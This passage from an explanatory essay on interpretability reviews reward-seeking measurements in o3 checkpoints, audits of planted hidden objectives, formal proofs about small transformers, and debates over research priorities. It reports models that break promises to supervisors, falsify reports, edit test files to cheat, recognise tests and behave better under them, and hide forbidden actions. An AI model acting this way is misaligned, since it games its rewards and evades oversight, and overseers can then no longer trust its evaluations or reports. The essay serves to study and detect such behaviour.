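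Constructing a network with a hidden bad behaviour does not show how likely training is to produce one, just as the compiled transformer for parity did not show that ordinary training would find one. People might wrongly conclude from the constructed network that training is likely to produce the behaviour, or that it only appears when somebody puts it there.

### What a written network lacks

Worries about hidden goals are mostly about training, where a developer rewards one thing and the model learns something else that happens to earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known cases. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right. A network meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken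 the X-ray.

A hand-coded network can't develop an unintended goal through training, because it has no training history. Its programmer can make a mistake, like the wrong constant that put a calendar network out by one day, or can write in a bad goal on purpose. Neither shows how a goal that nobody intended might arise. The small networks that learn to fit examples in their input did acquire an inner objective through training, but that objective is just to reduce the error on a few numbers.

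A written network also contains no information about its situation. A frontier model has learned from its training text how companies train and test language models, and it may behave differently when an input looks like a test. The fraction network has slots for letters and positions, but none for who is running it or why. If its author added something about tests, that would show only what the author chose to include. Researchers have to study trained models to find out whether training leads models to represent such things and act on them.

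### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

The study by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI depends on these missing ingredients. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too.

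They used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. For each comparison, they fine-tuned two copies of the same version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the copies had no example of an AI's behaviour to imitate.

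Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or take it for a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 took it for a test and wrote its code in the style that users were said to prefer.

In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, which it needs to finish a coding task. It broke the promise this often:

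| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before this fine-tuning. Documents in which OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made little difference when the grader wanted the task done. When the documents said the grader preferred honesty, the model broke its promise far less often. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

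The researchers gave the two parties opposite preferences because a simpler version of the method had failed. In early trials, they taught models only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must endorse EU law. Similarly, a model that cared only about users could copy the grader's taste because it assumed that users shared it. Documents saying that users want the opposite rule out that explanation.

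Most of the study used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader when the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other three. This makes it unlikely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected their choices in every conflict. However, the trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four tests the researchers examined most closely and mixed on the other two.

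Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose preferences they had planted. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the model itself, which had leaned towards the grader before they trained it and moved towards users with training. They may well be right, but the fault could lie in either the method or the training that planted the preference. If a method gives the wrong account of a Tracr network, the fault is in the method.

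Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, provided a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that tested their code. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Redwood already had the impression that the first model had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

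The upward trend comes from a single training run, and the versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. The researchers also have to assume that the only relevant thing the documents changed was what the models had learned about the grader. Even so, as a company trained a model to be more capable, the model's honesty came to depend more on what it had learned about its grader. This is evidence about how likely such a change is, which nobody could get from a constructed network.

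The study does not identify the mechanism. It also doesn't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights, because both would produce the same gap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, recommends checking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. It warns that training a model not to misbehave may only update what the model has learned about which behaviour gets rewarded.

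### Models with a planted objective

Planted preferences like those in gpt-oss-120b have become a separate test bed. Researchers who train a language model to have a particular objective know the goal but not how the network carries it out, whereas compiled networks have a known mechanism and no goal worth finding.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, is the best-known example. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit systematic mistakes in reward models, the automated graders used to train chatbots, and to conceal this. They first taught it about the mistakes and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

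Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts meant to elicit it. The fourth team, which did not find it, was the only one without access to the weights and the training data.

It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed, because the unsuccessful team lacked both kinds of access. The training data was also an unusually good clue, since it contained documents about the mistakes the model exploited. A goal that nobody intended might not leave such explicit evidence. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a public replication of the model, with its datasets, so that other groups can try their own methods. They report that techniques from the original exercise informed later audits of production models.

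A more recent method reduces the reliance on training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of the language model being studied. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. On a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data.

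The descriptions look much easier to use than a list of autoencoder features, but they have a similar weakness. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true, and the tests on synthetic features showed that reconstruction can be good even when most of the features are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods. In some of these studies, from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output.

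Researchers who plant an objective in a network can confirm that an auditing team named it, but they have no source program to check a claim that a certain attention head carries it out. Success in such an audit therefore doesn't show that anyone has understood the network.

The planted goals may also be unrepresentative. Højmark and colleagues suspect that their three test models learned surface patterns because the fine-tuning used relatively little data, and that deeply ingrained reward-seeking could be harder to detect. Still, unlike compiled networks, models with planted objectives are real language models with all their other abilities.

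### Proofs that cover every input

An audit can find a bad objective but can't show that there are no others. To rule something out, researchers need a proof, and most proofs so far concern programs and very small networks.

Jiang and colleagues prove facts about programs in C-RASP, the restricted language for describing transformers. One of their examples checks whether square brackets balance. With the names changed for readability, it is:

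```
opens    = #[
closes   = #]
bad      = opens < closes
balanced = (#bad = 0) and (opens = closes)
```

The symbol # counts the positions so far at which something is true. For the string `[]][`, the program computes:

| Symbol | opens | closes | bad | balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| ] | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| ] | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| [ | 2 | 2 | no | no |

The totals match at the end, but the program correctly rejects the string because a closing bracket came too early.

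Now suppose someone changes the third line to `bad = (opens + 1 = closes)`. The new line is less thorough. In `]]`, it flags the first bracket but not the second, since closes is then two ahead. Even so, the two programs always give the same final answer, and the proof is short:

1. At the start, neither program has flagged anything.
2. While that remains true, closes is never greater than opens.
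3. The next symbol changes only one of the totals, and only by one, so closes can get ahead by one at most.
4. If it does get ahead, both programs flag that position. If it doesn't, neither does.

Both programs therefore find their first violation at the same place and reject the string whatever follows. This argument covers strings of every length, which no finite set of tests could do.

Jiang and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning. They translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, where each count becomes a running total that depends on its previous value. A model checker then tries to prove that one program accepts only strings that another also accepts. If the second program checked only whether the bracket totals matched, the checker could prove that it accepts every string the first accepts. The reverse proof would fail because the second program accepts `][`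 and the first doesn't. Some questions about C-RASP are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case, so the checker won't always finish.

The larger obstacle is translating a trained network into a program. Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations into C-RASP work only for certain idealised transformers. Huang and colleagues' decompiler partly overcomes this limitation, but its programs only have to match the trained network on most inputs, so a proof about such a program would apply only approximately to the network.

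Researchers can also prove properties of trained weights directly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this for small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. The most obvious proof is to run the network on every possible list. This is manageable for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, since there are 64⁴ of them (about 17 million), but not for lists of 20, since there are about 10³⁶.

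A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Take a simplified network with one attention head, in which each number's attention weight becomes its score as a possible answer. If the largest number gets a weight of p, all the others together get 1 − p, so the answer is certain to be right whenever p is above 1/2. Suppose the largest number's attention score always exceeds every other number's by at least g. In a list of n different numbers, the softmax then gives

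p ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−g)).

For n = 4 and g = 2, p is at least 0.71, and the proof works. If each number's attention score is fixed, finding g requires comparing only 2,016 pairs of numbers instead of running the network on 17 million lists.

Trained networks are not this tidy. If imperfect copying can shift each answer's score by up to 0.1, the proof requires

p − 0.1 > (1 − p) + 0.1,

so p has to be above 0.6, and 0.71 is still enough. If the scores can shift by 0.3, p has to be above 0.8 and the proof fails. The network might still be right on every list, because the worst errors may never occur together, but the proof has to allow for the possibility.

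Gross and colleagues found that better understanding led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds. They identified the build-up of errors with no apparent structure as a key challenge. Each layer adds its own errors and may amplify those from earlier layers, which is a serious obstacle for a network with dozens of layers.

ARC tries to avoid this by seeking estimates instead of guaranteed bounds, so it doesn't have to assume the worst case for every error. Estimates might eventually scale better than proofs. For now, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match the efficiency of random sampling on most of its larger networks, which are still tiny. No comparable guarantee seems to exist for any language model that people use.

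### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what to work on next, given how far these methods are from frontier models. ARC thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Its small networks do tasks that language models do easily. ARC argues that if nobody can explain a few hundred parameters devoted to one such task, there is little prospect of fully explaining billions that do thousands of tasks. It wants explaining networks of a few hundred parameters to become "pretty easy" first.

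In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued against trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The company's interpretability team had stopped doing so and now looks for problems in current models where knowledge of the internals might help. The team was disappointed by progress on full explanations, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still leave substantial errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. Models have also begun to use tools and reason at length, so explaining a single token covers less of what they do. The team sees no sign that networks designed to be readable will become efficient enough for frontier models.

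Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work. The researchers were able to discover that the test results were misleading without a full account of the model.

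The 8% figure is less reliable because subtracting a direction can have side effects. Some of the bad behaviour might come from these side effects rather than from the model failing to recognise the test. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this is a core difficulty. Researchers could tell the two causes apart in a network whose mechanism they knew, but such networks have no evaluation awareness to suppress.

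The team draws a similar lesson from its own 2024 research on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, and later concluded that this had taught it little. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

Google DeepMind therefore wants researchers to choose tasks with a clear measure of success, such as uncovering a planted goal, and to try simple methods first. It also warns that a lie detector that flags only cases where a model writes "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss any deception the model doesn't spell out.

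The Google DeepMind team prefers research that should produce useful results within about ten years. Some researchers object that important science often starts from curiosity, without a plan for using the results, and worry that such a limit would exclude the most important discoveries. The team replies that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that people easily fool themselves when their research lacks feedback. It doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but it calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

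The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. ARC also hopes for practical gains along the way, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as interpretability. The remaining disagreement is partly about what people need to know. The Sonnet audit caught a problem that the usual tests had missed, and was useful immediately. But no number of such successes would show that a model has no other hidden problems, which is what ARC ultimately wants to show. Barez and colleagues, however, warn that people could base safety guarantees on an understanding that is still incomplete.

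A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had produced the toy models of superposition and the study of counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved in Google DeepMind's direction. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, and that it also studies model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

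Monitoring what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

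These are good reasons for a company to change its priorities, but they are mostly about urgency and don't show that full understanding is impossible. One researcher, Cammarata, has recently become much more optimistic about it, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, seemed interpretable. After later improvements in architecture, 99–100% of them were interpretable, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, and can study networks directly without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

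If that is right, Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have turned away from full explanations just as they were becoming feasible. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and some evidence from language models points against it. In the small dense model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories, neurons did not score far above guessing on an interpretability test. It is also possible to know what makes each neuron fire without knowing what the network computes with it, as was the case with the transistors in the Apple I's processor. Cammarata and colleagues wrote working replacements for the curve detectors. Doing the same for a substantial part of a language model would be much stronger evidence than labelling its neurons.
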